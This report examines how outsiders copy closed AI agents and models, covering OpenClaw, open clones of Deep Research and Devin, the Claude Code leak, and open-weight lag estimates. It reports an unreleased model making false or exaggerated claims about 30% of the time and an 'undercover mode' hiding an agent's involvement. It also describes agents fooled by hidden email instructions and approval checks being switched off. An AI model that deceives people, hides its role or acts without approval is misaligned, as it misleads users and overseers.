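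OpenClaw works with many models, but the choice of model affects quality and security. A reviewer in Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* found that everything worked "dramatically better" with Claude, particularly Opus. Steinberger advised users against cheap models and small local ones because attackers can fool them more easily. For privacy-minded users, a local model keeps their data on their own computer but is more likely to follow instructions in a malicious email.

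The company products closest to OpenClaw each lacked or restricted some part of this design.

| | OpenClaw, mid-February 2026 | Operator at launch, January 2025 | Claude Code, mid-February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | The user's computer | A browser in OpenAI's cloud | The user's computer |
| How the user reaches it | Ordinary messaging apps | OpenAI's website | Mainly a terminal, the window where programmers type commands |
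| Work while the user is away | Wakes itself every 30 minutes by default | Pauses on email sites | No documented scheduler |
| Approval | Largely up to the user | Asks before emails and purchases | Asks unless the user turns the checks off |

Operator is a dated comparison for a 2026 product, but OpenAI kept similar confirmations and a Watch Mode in Atlas, its later browser agent.

### Why a volunteer could release it

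A company has to choose permissions that suit all its customers, including those who don't read warnings. An open-source developer can publish the code with instructions and let each user decide how much access to give the agent. The essay *Who is OpenClaw for?* compares running OpenClaw to administering a server. The user has to keep a background program running, obtain access keys, link messaging accounts and inspect any skills that strangers have written. In principle, someone who can do all this can also judge the risk.

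Many people installed OpenClaw without the technical knowledge Steinberger thought it required. Newcomers to the project's chat server asked him what a terminal was. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he replied, "If you're asking me those questions, you shouldn't use it," but they installed it anyway. The newsletter AI with Remy quotes him as warning, "Most non-techies should not install this. It's not finished." He also complained that people had put the control panel on the public internet despite instructions in his documentation not to.

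Steinberger said he would make OpenClaw simpler to set up only once it was safe enough to recommend to his mother. Until then, the difficult installation was supposed to keep beginners out, but users could start a guided set-up by pasting a single line into a terminal. The argument that users accepted the risk is convincing for experienced programmers but much weaker for people who did not understand what they were installing.

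Reputation also matters more to a company. Suppose a million customers each gave Operator one task a day. At OpenAI's error rates, even if confirmations removed 90% of the serious mistakes, about 5,000 customers would still suffer a serious mistake every day. Many would blame OpenAI, and some would talk to journalists. A million OpenClaw users would suffer at least as much harm if their agents were no more reliable, but the responsibility would be spread among the users, the volunteers and the model's supplier. Zaremba's remark about "tons of hate" suggests that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about this reaction.

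Companies probably also face more legal risk than volunteers do, although the evidence for this is thinner. When Amazon objected to the Comet browser, it could threaten an established company, Perplexity. A volunteer who gives away code has no paying customers and far less money to pursue, and open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage. Volunteers can still face legal complaints, as Steinberger did when Anthropic objected to his software's name, but that trademark dispute did not require him to limit what the software could do.

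OpenClaw users pay for their own models. A scheduled check, called a heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. If each check sends 20,000 tokens to a model that costs $5 per million tokens, the user pays $4.80 a day, or about $144 a month, even when the agent has nothing to do. Suppliers often charge less for repeated text, so the real bill may be lower. Even so, a company that included such a service in a $20 subscription could easily lose money on it. Steinberger estimated that he was losing between $10,000 and $20,000 a month on the project, even without paying for his users' models.

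Steinberger set up OpenClaw for a friend on an Anthropic subscription of about $100 a month, and within days the friend had upgraded to the $200 plan. Anthropic then blocked him because, according to Steinberger, its rules did not permit that use of a subscription. Anthropic could cut off only its own model, so the friend kept the agent and switched to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax for $10 a month.

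Steinberger explains his success more simply, saying that his competitors "all take themselves too serious". He enjoyed experimenting in public and did not mind releasing something rough. In the early days he ran his own agent in a public chat room with no isolation, protected only by an instruction to obey nobody but him. A large company would probably not test a product that way.

Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a researcher at IBM, argued that OpenClaw challenges the idea that one provider must control an agent's model, memory, tools and security. OpenClaw showed that a small group of volunteers could make an agent that many people wanted. However, El Maghraoui warned that an agent without proper controls could create major vulnerabilities, especially at work.

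### Whether companies held it back

The reports about Operator do not show that companies had built a personal agent like OpenClaw and shelved it, which is one possible meaning of the claim that they "held this back". Operator was confined to a browser, and OpenAI released it ten months before Steinberger made his first commit. The second agent in the Freethink report, which could operate apps on the user's device, sounds closer to OpenClaw. But the report describes an agent in development, and OpenAI may have stopped work on it, merged it into another product or failed to make it work well enough. Steinberger was surprised that no company had built what he wanted, but an outsider could not know whether a company had built it in secret.

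Claude Code is the main reason to doubt that companies were withholding the ability itself. Steinberger was already using it in April 2025, and his prototype would have done almost nothing without it. The developer Nick Saraev, quoted by AI with Remy, dismissed the finished product as "Opus 4.5 wrapped around Telegram, plus cron" (a standard program for running jobs at set times). Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for general work, was also available by the time OpenClaw became famous.

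Coding agents already offered permissions as broad as OpenClaw's. Claude Code has an option called "dangerously skip permissions" that turns off its requests for approval. Steinberger said that every engineer he knew used this option or its equivalent in Codex, and that OpenClaw was in many ways not much different. He is right that the programs have similar access to the computer. But OpenClaw's users also connected it to their messaging accounts and left it running while they slept, so it could read text from strangers when nobody was there to notice if it behaved oddly.

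Saraev's description therefore leaves out two important features. Willison called scheduling one of the "killer" features of OpenClaw and its imitators, and control from a phone one of OpenClaw's big selling points. In mid-February Claude Code had no documented way to run jobs on a schedule, and Anthropic added an official way to control a session on one's own computer from a phone only later that month. A programmer could have built substitutes for both, as Steinberger did, but most other people could not.

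Companies may also have avoided an always-on assistant because it did not work well enough or cost too much. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator did best on short, repeatable tasks and struggled with calendars. Trouble with calendars would be a serious weakness in an assistant. A year later, OpenClaw still completed fewer than a third of the tasks in the test by Salman and colleagues. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* quotes the technology writer Federico Viticci, who used OpenClaw to make a virtual remote control for his television and a spoken morning report, and called it "a boutique, nerdy project right now". A company could reasonably have decided that the market was still small.

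These explanations fit different restrictions. Cost is the most likely reason Anthropic kept OpenClaw off its flat-rate subscriptions, since people could still run OpenClaw on another supplier's model. Poor reliability would explain why OpenAI promoted Operator for groceries and concert tickets. Neither cost nor reliability explains very well why Operator paused on email sites when the user looked away. Hidden instructions can do particular harm in email, and OpenAI said it required supervision there because of the risk of exposing sensitive information.

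Safety concerns explain the companies' delay most convincingly for agents that work unattended. OpenAI relied on confirmation prompts to prevent most of the damage from Operator's mistakes, and these prompts only help if someone is there to read them. An agent that answers email overnight must either wait until morning for approval or act without it, and Steinberger let his users decide which.

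## Copying closed agents and exposing unreleased features

Steinberger built an agent because he wanted one that nobody sold. Other open-source developers have tried to copy a specific closed agent soon after its launch. They often had a working scaffold within days, but the early copies either scored lower than the original or had no comparable score. Outsiders have also learned about agents from the companies' own software. Some found features that a company had shipped but left turned off, and in March 2026 Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code by mistake.

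### Rebuilding an agent from its description

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), published two days later, describes a 24-hour attempt to reproduce it. The team knew what the agent did and how it had scored, but OpenAI had disclosed little about its scaffold.

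Hugging Face's copy of OpenAI's deep research agent correctly answered 55.15% of a public set of GAIA questions. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports 67.36% for the original. Hugging Face got this far in a day partly by borrowing a text-only browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, an open agent from Microsoft that had scored about 46%. The team also had the model write its actions as short programs, so a single step could run several searches and combine the results. When the model used the more common format of one structured request at a time, the score fell to 33%.

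The copy's browser could not see images or page layouts, but lacking OpenAI's specially trained model was probably a bigger handicap. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a version of its o3 model on browsing tasks, and nobody could repeat that training in a day. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* states that the copy used open models. That appears to be wrong, since Hugging Face listed switching to open models as future work and users of its public demo received error messages from OpenAI's service.

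The startup Cognition announced Devin, an agent for software engineering, on 12 March 2024. Gergely's *AI coding agents* noted that Devin was closed, that most people could not get access and that outsiders did not know how it worked. Even so, OpenDevin (2024), a project to replicate it, had a code repository by early the next morning. The repository may have been almost empty at first, and noze's *OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin)* describes the project as emerging within a few weeks. The project took the name OpenHands that September.

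OpenHands and the original Devin have no directly comparable scores. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) states that Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks (13.86%) in a random quarter of SWE-bench. Neubig and Wang reported in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (2024) that OpenHands solved 41.7% of the smaller 300-task version that November. By then OpenHands was using a newer Claude model, so its software explains only part of this result.

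SWE-agent allows a closer comparison with Devin. It solved 12.29% of the full SWE-bench benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI*. Devin was tested on a sample of 570 tasks, so its score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, and the two may have been equally good. But the group that built SWE-agent also created SWE-bench, and may well have started work on the agent before it heard of Devin.

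Manus, a general-purpose agent from a Chinese company, initially required an invitation. On the front page of their project, *OpenManus*, Liang, Xiang and colleagues promise an agent that needs no invite code and report launching a prototype "within 3 hours", which probably means three hours of work, not three hours after Manus appeared. Thompson's *OpenManus Achieves 33,000 GitHub Stars in Under 10 Days* dates the launch to 6 March 2025, and Ecosyste.ms' *OpenManus* (2025) lists a separate project with the same name and aim that began that day. Both projects existed before Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) reported on Manus on 11 March in *China’s Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*.

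Liang and colleagues belonged to the team behind MetaGPT, an established open-source agent project. They called OpenManus "a simple implementation" and gave no test score for it on the front page. Their work shows how quickly experienced developers can build something that resembles a new product, but not how well it works.

The last of the four originals, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, came with a detailed paper in May 2025. AlphaEvolve asks language models to rewrite a program, scores each new version automatically and uses the best versions as starting points for the next round. In *OpenEvolve*, Sharma (2025) recalls deciding to replicate AlphaEvolve and release the result as open source. On 19 June, Wong (2025) described OpenEvolve as already available, so the first copy took about five weeks at most.

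Both systems tried to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best packing by humans stood at about 2.634, and AlphaEvolve improved on it by 0.07%, reaching about 2.636. By Wong's account, OpenEvolve reached 99.94% of AlphaEvolve's result with some manual prompting and a two-stage process. It still missed most of the improvement, because its 0.06% shortfall was nearly as large as AlphaEvolve's gain over the human record.

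OpenEvolve's developers now say that it matches the published result. Whether others can reproduce this depends on the set-up. Wizwand's *Mathematical Optimization on Circle Packing Square n=26* (2026) lists runs with two newer models in which OpenEvolve reached only 2.541. In the same list, ShinkaEvolve, a later open system, reached 2.636 with one of those models and 2.541 with the other. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

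AlphaEvolve's practical results are harder for outsiders to check. Wong mentions a 0.7% improvement in Google's data centre scheduling and a 1% cut in the training time of its Gemini models. Outside developers don't have the data centres or the training code they would need to repeat those tests.

| Original and copy | Time to first copy | Original's score | Copy's score | What the copy lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
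| Deep Research, Open Deep Research | 2 days | 67.36% on GAIA | 55.15% on GAIA | A model trained for browsing and a visual browser |
| Devin, OpenHands | 1 day to a repository, perhaps weeks to a working agent | 13.86% on a quarter of SWE-bench | None on the same tasks | Knowledge of Devin's design |
| Manus, OpenManus | About 1 day | No shared test | No shared test | A measured level of performance |
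| AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve | At most about 5 weeks | 2.636 on circle packing | 99.94% of the original's result | Google's computing systems, and full automation on this problem |

The times in this table measure different events, so an average of the four would mean very little. Hugging Face had a tested agent after two days, while OpenDevin had a public statement of intent and perhaps little else after one day.

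### Finding a feature in shipped software

A feature flag lets a company test an unannounced feature with its staff in the same program that customers run, and switch it on for a few people at a time. But customers can examine its code.

Connor Turland found Claude Code's multi-agent mode by having Claude Code inspect its own program. On 18 December 2025, he reported that it contained a built-in system with 13 operations for creating a team of agents and coordinating their work (Turland, 2026, *What is the Claude Code Swarm feature?*).

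In this mode, one agent leads the team and divides up the work. One teammate might build a login page while another writes tests for it. Each has its own working memory, so the details of one task don't crowd out those of another. Claude Code could already start helper agents, but Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, explains that those could only report back to the main agent. Teammates can message each other and claim tasks from a shared list. They also start with the lead's permissions, so if a user has turned off approval requests for the lead, the teammates won't ask for approval either.

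In January 2026 the programmer Mike Kelly turned the discovery into a community tool, claude-sneakpeek, that let other people use the mode. Anthropic officially released the mode on 5 February, 49 days after Turland's report. Turland's is the only dated account of the discovery, and he works on a product built around Claude Code, but Osmani confirms that developers had found the hidden mode before its release.

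The code looked complete in December, but the feature still had problems in February. Osmani described it as experimental, and users had to turn it on in their settings. The lead agent sometimes did the work itself instead of delegating it, and teammates sometimes didn't mark a job as finished, which blocked any job that depended on it. Hidden code can therefore show that a company has built a feature, but not that the feature is ready for customers.

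Kelly's users got Anthropic's own implementation, whereas Hugging Face had to write one itself. Anthropic also kept more control, since the mode still ran on its models and the company could change or remove the code in the next update. The ability was not entirely new, because outside tools such as Claude-Flow already coordinated several copies of Claude Code.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, nearly all of Claude Code's source code became public. Companies usually scramble closed code before distributing it, but Anthropic had accidentally released an update with a debugging file, called a source map, that led back to the readable original. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, noticed the file and publicised it. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the leak contained more than 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files, and dates the update to 30 March.

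The leak exposed the scaffold but not Claude's weights, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

Competitors could now study how a successful agent handles long jobs. For instance, Claude Code always keeps a short index of its memory in the prompt and opens the full notes only when it needs them. Each of its more than 40 tools has its own permission checks. These details could save a rival some work, but they probably would not raise its test scores much, since several open scaffolds already performed about as well as Claude Code with the same model.

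The unreleased features attracted more attention. One was KAIROS, an agent that would run permanently in the background. A related process, autoDream, would merge duplicate notes in its memory and remove contradictions. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* describes dozens of features that appeared fully built, while *Inside Claude Code* treats the disabled flags as a sign of work in progress. Either way, Anthropic had been developing an always-on agent by March 2026, although the code alone does not reveal the company's launch plans.

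Some of the exposed material concerned honesty. An "undercover mode" let the agent contribute to public software projects without revealing its involvement. According to internal notes, one version of an unreleased model, codenamed Capybara, made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Companies seldom publish such results during a model's development.

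Anthropic removed the package from the public registry and GitHub, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies. The company blamed human error in packaging the release and promised measures to prevent a repeat. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, according to Nolan, and Anthropic had taken that code down too.

Axios reported that copies of the code spread across GitHub within hours. Rewrites followed, including UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, written in the programming language Rust. Its developers call it the fastest project ever to pass 100,000 GitHub stars and say they built it with oh-my-codex, an add-on for OpenAI's coding agent. On the afternoon of 31 March, Nolan still described open-source versions of the leaked scaffold as something developers might attempt. Claw Code's front page gives no start date or test scores, so it does not show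 how long the rewrite took or how well it works.

The leak was accidental and did not make the code open source, because Anthropic gave nobody permission to use, change or share it. Anthropic had also written all of these features itself, so the leak is not evidence that volunteers built them first.

Whether a rewrite like Claw Code is legal depends partly on how its developers made it. Copyright generally protects a program's code but not the ideas behind it or what it does. Anyone may write a new agent that behaves like Claude Code, but translating the original files into Rust could require Anthropic's permission. To avoid this problem, companies sometimes use a "clean room", in which one group studies the original and describes its behaviour, and a second group that has never seen the code writes a new program from that description.

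Using an AI model makes that separation harder to prove. If a developer gives a model the leaked files and asks for the same program in Rust, the process resembles translation even if no line matches. The developer has a better case if the model receives only a description of what the program should do, but the model may have been trained on the leaked code. US copyright law requires a human author, so the rewriters might not own the parts of their version that are purely AI-generated. Anthropic could have the same problem with any parts of Claude Code that a model wrote without enough human direction.

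UltraWorkers says it does not claim ownership of the original source material and has no affiliation with Anthropic, but neither statement would give it permission to adapt the code.

### Cottier's method and the GPT-2 precedent

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers obtained models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May 2020.

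Cottier selected language models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations from an existing database of AI systems and chose nine cases for close study. He used public documents and conversations with about 30 experts to record each model's dates, costs, team and performance. Cottier's *Background for “Understanding the diffusion of large language models”* explains that he deliberately included two projects that seemed to have failed to produce a model like GPT-3.

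He then asked how each developer had acquired the technology:

- **Open publication:** the original developer makes the model, code or data public.
- **Replication:** another developer trains a model with the same architecture and gets within 2% of the original's performance.
- **Incremental research:** a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result.
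- **Multiple discovery:** two developers reach the same idea independently, often by building on the same earlier work.

By this standard, the first replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Cottier admits that the 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and OPT-175B only just met it. DeepMind had built a better model, Gopher, after only seven months, but did not publish it until December 2021. The measured delay therefore depends on whether it ends when someone builds a comparable model or when outsiders can use one.

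The main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. Cottier estimated that OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million. Hugging Face could copy Deep Research's scaffold in a day because it did not have to train anything.

Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* also tries to estimate when something like GPT-3 would have arrived without OpenAI. It combines three estimates, two from trends in training computation and one from a researcher's remark, which imply delays of about 25, 2 and 12 months. Weighted at 30%, 50% and 20%, they average 11 months. The estimates differ so much that this average is very uncertain, but the method at least tries to account for what would have happened anyway, which a count of days between a launch and a copy does not.

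Cottier's categories need some changes to fit agents. Outsiders cannot check whether a copy has the same architecture as a closed scaffold. Even if they could, Open Deep Research would fail the 2% test because it scored 12 points below the original. Cottier left out leaks because they played no apparent role in his cases, and none of his four categories covers a hidden feature in shipped software.

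GPT-2 is an earlier example of outsiders copying something a company had withheld. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) but withheld the full version because of concerns about malicious use. It planned a staged release of progressively larger versions while it watched for misuse. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the full model.

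Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues then described in *OpenGPT-2* how a team at Brown University had trained its own full-size model and put the weights online. They argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if the model was hard to replicate. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says the company had kept to its original plan even though other developers had released larger models since August.

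Staged release therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by less than nine months. The Brown team had to find enough computing power to train a large model. Copying only a scaffold doesn't require this, so withholding a scaffold alone is likely to cause a shorter delay.

### Failed copies and independent inventions

The four modern cases are well known partly because the copies attracted attention, which makes copying look faster and easier than it usually is. Suppose developers try to copy 20 closed agents, and five succeed within a week and the other 15 give up. If only the successes become famous, a researcher will conclude that copying an agent takes a week at most.

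A better study would start with a list of closed agents, such as the 30 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and search for attempts to copy each one. It would include agents without a successful copy and record how long they had gone uncopied. The two failed projects in Cottier's study reduce this bias but do not remove it, because he could include only attempts he had heard about.

Researchers can also mistake independent invention for copying. *Agents Go Deep* notes that an open-source project called gpt-researcher was already running agent-based web searches in 2023. Google launched its own Deep Research product in December 2024, two months before OpenAI's. Hugging Face openly set out to copy OpenAI's product, but gpt-researcher predates that product, so not every open research agent began as a copy of it.

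A project's stated purpose helps to distinguish the two. OpenDevin's early front page named Devin as its target, and OpenManus referred to Manus in its name and slogan. The dates of the first code changes also help, because code written before a product's announcement cannot copy what the announcement revealed. Even a deliberate copy may rely heavily on older work, as Hugging Face's did.

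## How far and how soon open systems match a withheld model

Developers can copy a scaffold in days, but matching a withheld model requires training another one. On broad tests in 2026, the best open-weight models were usually two to six months behind the best publicly available closed models. They were further behind on long hacking tasks and on tests with secret questions. This gap became a practical concern when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and within days outsiders tried to reproduce the model's security findings.

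### Reproducing Mythos's findings

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a group of technology companies that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that around 40 organisations had access, including Glasswing's 12 members. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. The few it described publicly included flaws in two operating systems, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

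AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws, tested how much of this work other models could do. Its founder, Fort, explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company copied out the functions that contained the flaws, gave each one to eight models with some background information, and asked for a security assessment. The models, most of which were open-weight, had no tools and gave a single answer.

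All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens and used only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. The models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a subtle arithmetic mistake. Fort graded their answers from A+ to F.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired function, so AISLE ran most of the models on that function, usually three times each.

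| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

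In 13 of the 19 runs on repaired code, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A model that always finds the flaw but also raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the safe functions would report 667 flaws, only one of them real. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function looks much like the faulty one and AISLE's prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws. Even so, a perfect score on faulty code means little if the model also flags the repaired version.

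Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) describes a test that was closer to a real search. The company ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, the open-source coding agent. The agent divided files into sections, then searched each one with access to the rest of the project. According to *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, a summary of the work, the two models each found the FreeBSD flaw and flaws in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Only Claude found the OpenBSD flaw, also in all three runs. Vidoc also tested the models on flaws in two other programs, and called its overall result mixed.

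Vidoc Security tested two closed models, so its test is not evidence about open weights. It does show that Anthropic could not keep this kind of bug-finding from the public by withholding Mythos, because anyone could pay for the two models and download the scaffold for free. Vidoc concluded that the remaining difficulty was making the whole process reliable.

### The objection about isolated code

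AISLE had already completed much of the search by choosing the function that contained the flaw. A real search may begin with hundreds of thousands of files and no indication of where a flaw is or whether one exists. Some of AISLE's prompts also hinted at the kind of mistake to consider. People who cited the result often left out these details. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, for example, credits AISLE with replicating many of Anthropic's published examples, which is more than AISLE claimed.

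*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this objection in detail. AISLE did not show that a cheap open model, given a large body of code and asked for security problems, could find the flaws that Mythos found. The essay cites an experiment by Semgrep, which makes code-scanning products, as a direct test of this. Semgrep tested open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, under conditions similar to Mythos's. This design suits the question better than AISLE's because Mythos had to locate the flaws as well as recognise them.

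Fort accepts that his results are an upper limit on what the same models would achieve in a fully automatic search, but he argues that a good scaffold isolates code anyway. Anthropic's scaffold ranked files by how exposed they were to attackers, and AISLE's system narrows the search in a similar way. Cheap models could then examine far more code for the same money.

This reply is only partly convincing. A scaffold can give a model one function at a time, but nearly all of those functions will be sound, and only GPT-OSS-120b reliably recognised the repaired FreeBSD code as safe. Something else has to discard the false alarms, for instance by running the program to see whether it crashes. AISLE did not test the small models in a system like that. It has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects using a range of models, but Fort does not say how much of that work the small open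 models did. AISLE also has a commercial interest in the claim that the surrounding system matters more than the model.

Finding a flaw is also easier than building an attack that uses it. None of the models in AISLE's test thought of the method that Mythos had used against FreeBSD, and AISLE did not check whether their alternative ideas would work. Fort suggests that models like Mythos are clearly ahead at building attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report, dated 29 October 2026, that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. This is easier than what Mythos did in April, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was.

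Another closed model caught up with Mythos much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, after Mythos Preview. Both companies still controlled who could use these abilities freely. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and offered a less restricted one only to vetted defenders. Axios relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos.

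### How to calculate a lag

A handful of famous flaws cannot show how far behind open models are in general. For that, researchers compare scores on larger sets of tests and express the difference as a lag:

lag = date the open model's weights came out − date a closed model first scored at least as high

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag between closed and open-weight models on the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing company Artificial Analysis tracks models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

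The same method can measure how far behind the best open model is on any given day. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open model, and 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level. This lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so an estimate made just before a major open release will be longer than one made just after it.

Lags also vary widely between releases. Raschka calculates a lag of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

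A lag in days does not show how far ahead the leaders are now. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on 3 December with a score of 368, 31 points above Kimi. Kimi's lag would have been 93 days even if Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 500, because the lag is counted from the date when a closed model first matched Kimi's score.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mythos gives a rough idea of how much this matters. On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, which Axios described as a Mythos-level model for general use. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, so open-weight models had passed that level by 4 November at the latest, 148 days after Fable 5's release but 211 days after the Mythos announcement.

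If Mythos Preview would have scored no higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, open developers took up to seven months to match a withheld model. Measuring the lag from public releases leaves out two of those months. But the index measures general ability, so Kimi could pass Fable 5 on it without matching Mythos Preview at hacking.

### Why the estimates differ

Most published estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best closed models. The estimates agree less than this range suggests, because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

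The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how many months the best open-weight model was behind the best closed ones. The average gap was four months, up from three in its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025.

These scores are uncertain, so Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. The open model had to come out ahead in at least 5% of random resamples of the data. When Epoch instead required the open model to score higher, the average gap rose to six months.

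Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, shows how the two rules work. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. But the plausible scores ranged from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro. A rule that allows for this overlap can count Gemini 3 Pro as matched, which gives a later starting date and a shorter lag.

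Both rules are valid, but for different purposes. The lenient one suits a defender who wants to know how soon an open model could plausibly have an ability, while a customer choosing between two products may prefer the strict one.

The kind of task matters at least as much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on two kinds of hacking test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. The second requires a model to carry out a long attack on simulated computer networks by itself. The main simulation has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

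AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The low end of the newer range comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released four months earlier. The high end comes from a long simulation, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

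The same two open models appear in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart that calculates lags from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Both were closest to the frontier on this general index and furthest from it on the long attack.

| Open-weight model | General index | Short hacking tasks | Long simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (level with GPT-5.4) | 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) | Almost 7 months (level with Opus 4.5) |
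| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (level with Sonnet 4.6) | 5 months (level with Opus 4.5) | At least about 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the long attack falls at or beyond the end of AISI's headline range, which describes only the best open model. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long job. A better scaffold might help with the second problem, and AISI did not tune its set-up to maximize the open models' performance, so the lag for a skilled attacker could be somewhat shorter than AISI measured. However, the simulated networks had no defenders.

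Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It fitted one trend to METR's time horizons for closed models and another to those for open models, then measured the time between the two. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, on these trends, time horizons double every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

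If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within about 15 months. That is a reason to be cautious about the fitted trends, which may reflect a few good open releases in a short period. Mozilla supports open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. The 4.4-month figure is still believable because it is close to Epoch's.

### Secret questions and wider gaps

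The estimated lag is longer when developers cannot see the test questions in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight with private questions and nine with public ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both figures come from one study using one method, so they are better evidence that keeping questions private affects the estimate than a comparison between separate studies would be. The data include only about 110 results, so the exact number of months is uncertain.

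Developers may train models on material that resembles a public test, which raises the models' scores on that test more than their general ability. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, and warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too low. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), and the companies that follow them, often in China, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Part of the lag may be the time it takes for the price of these environments to fall.

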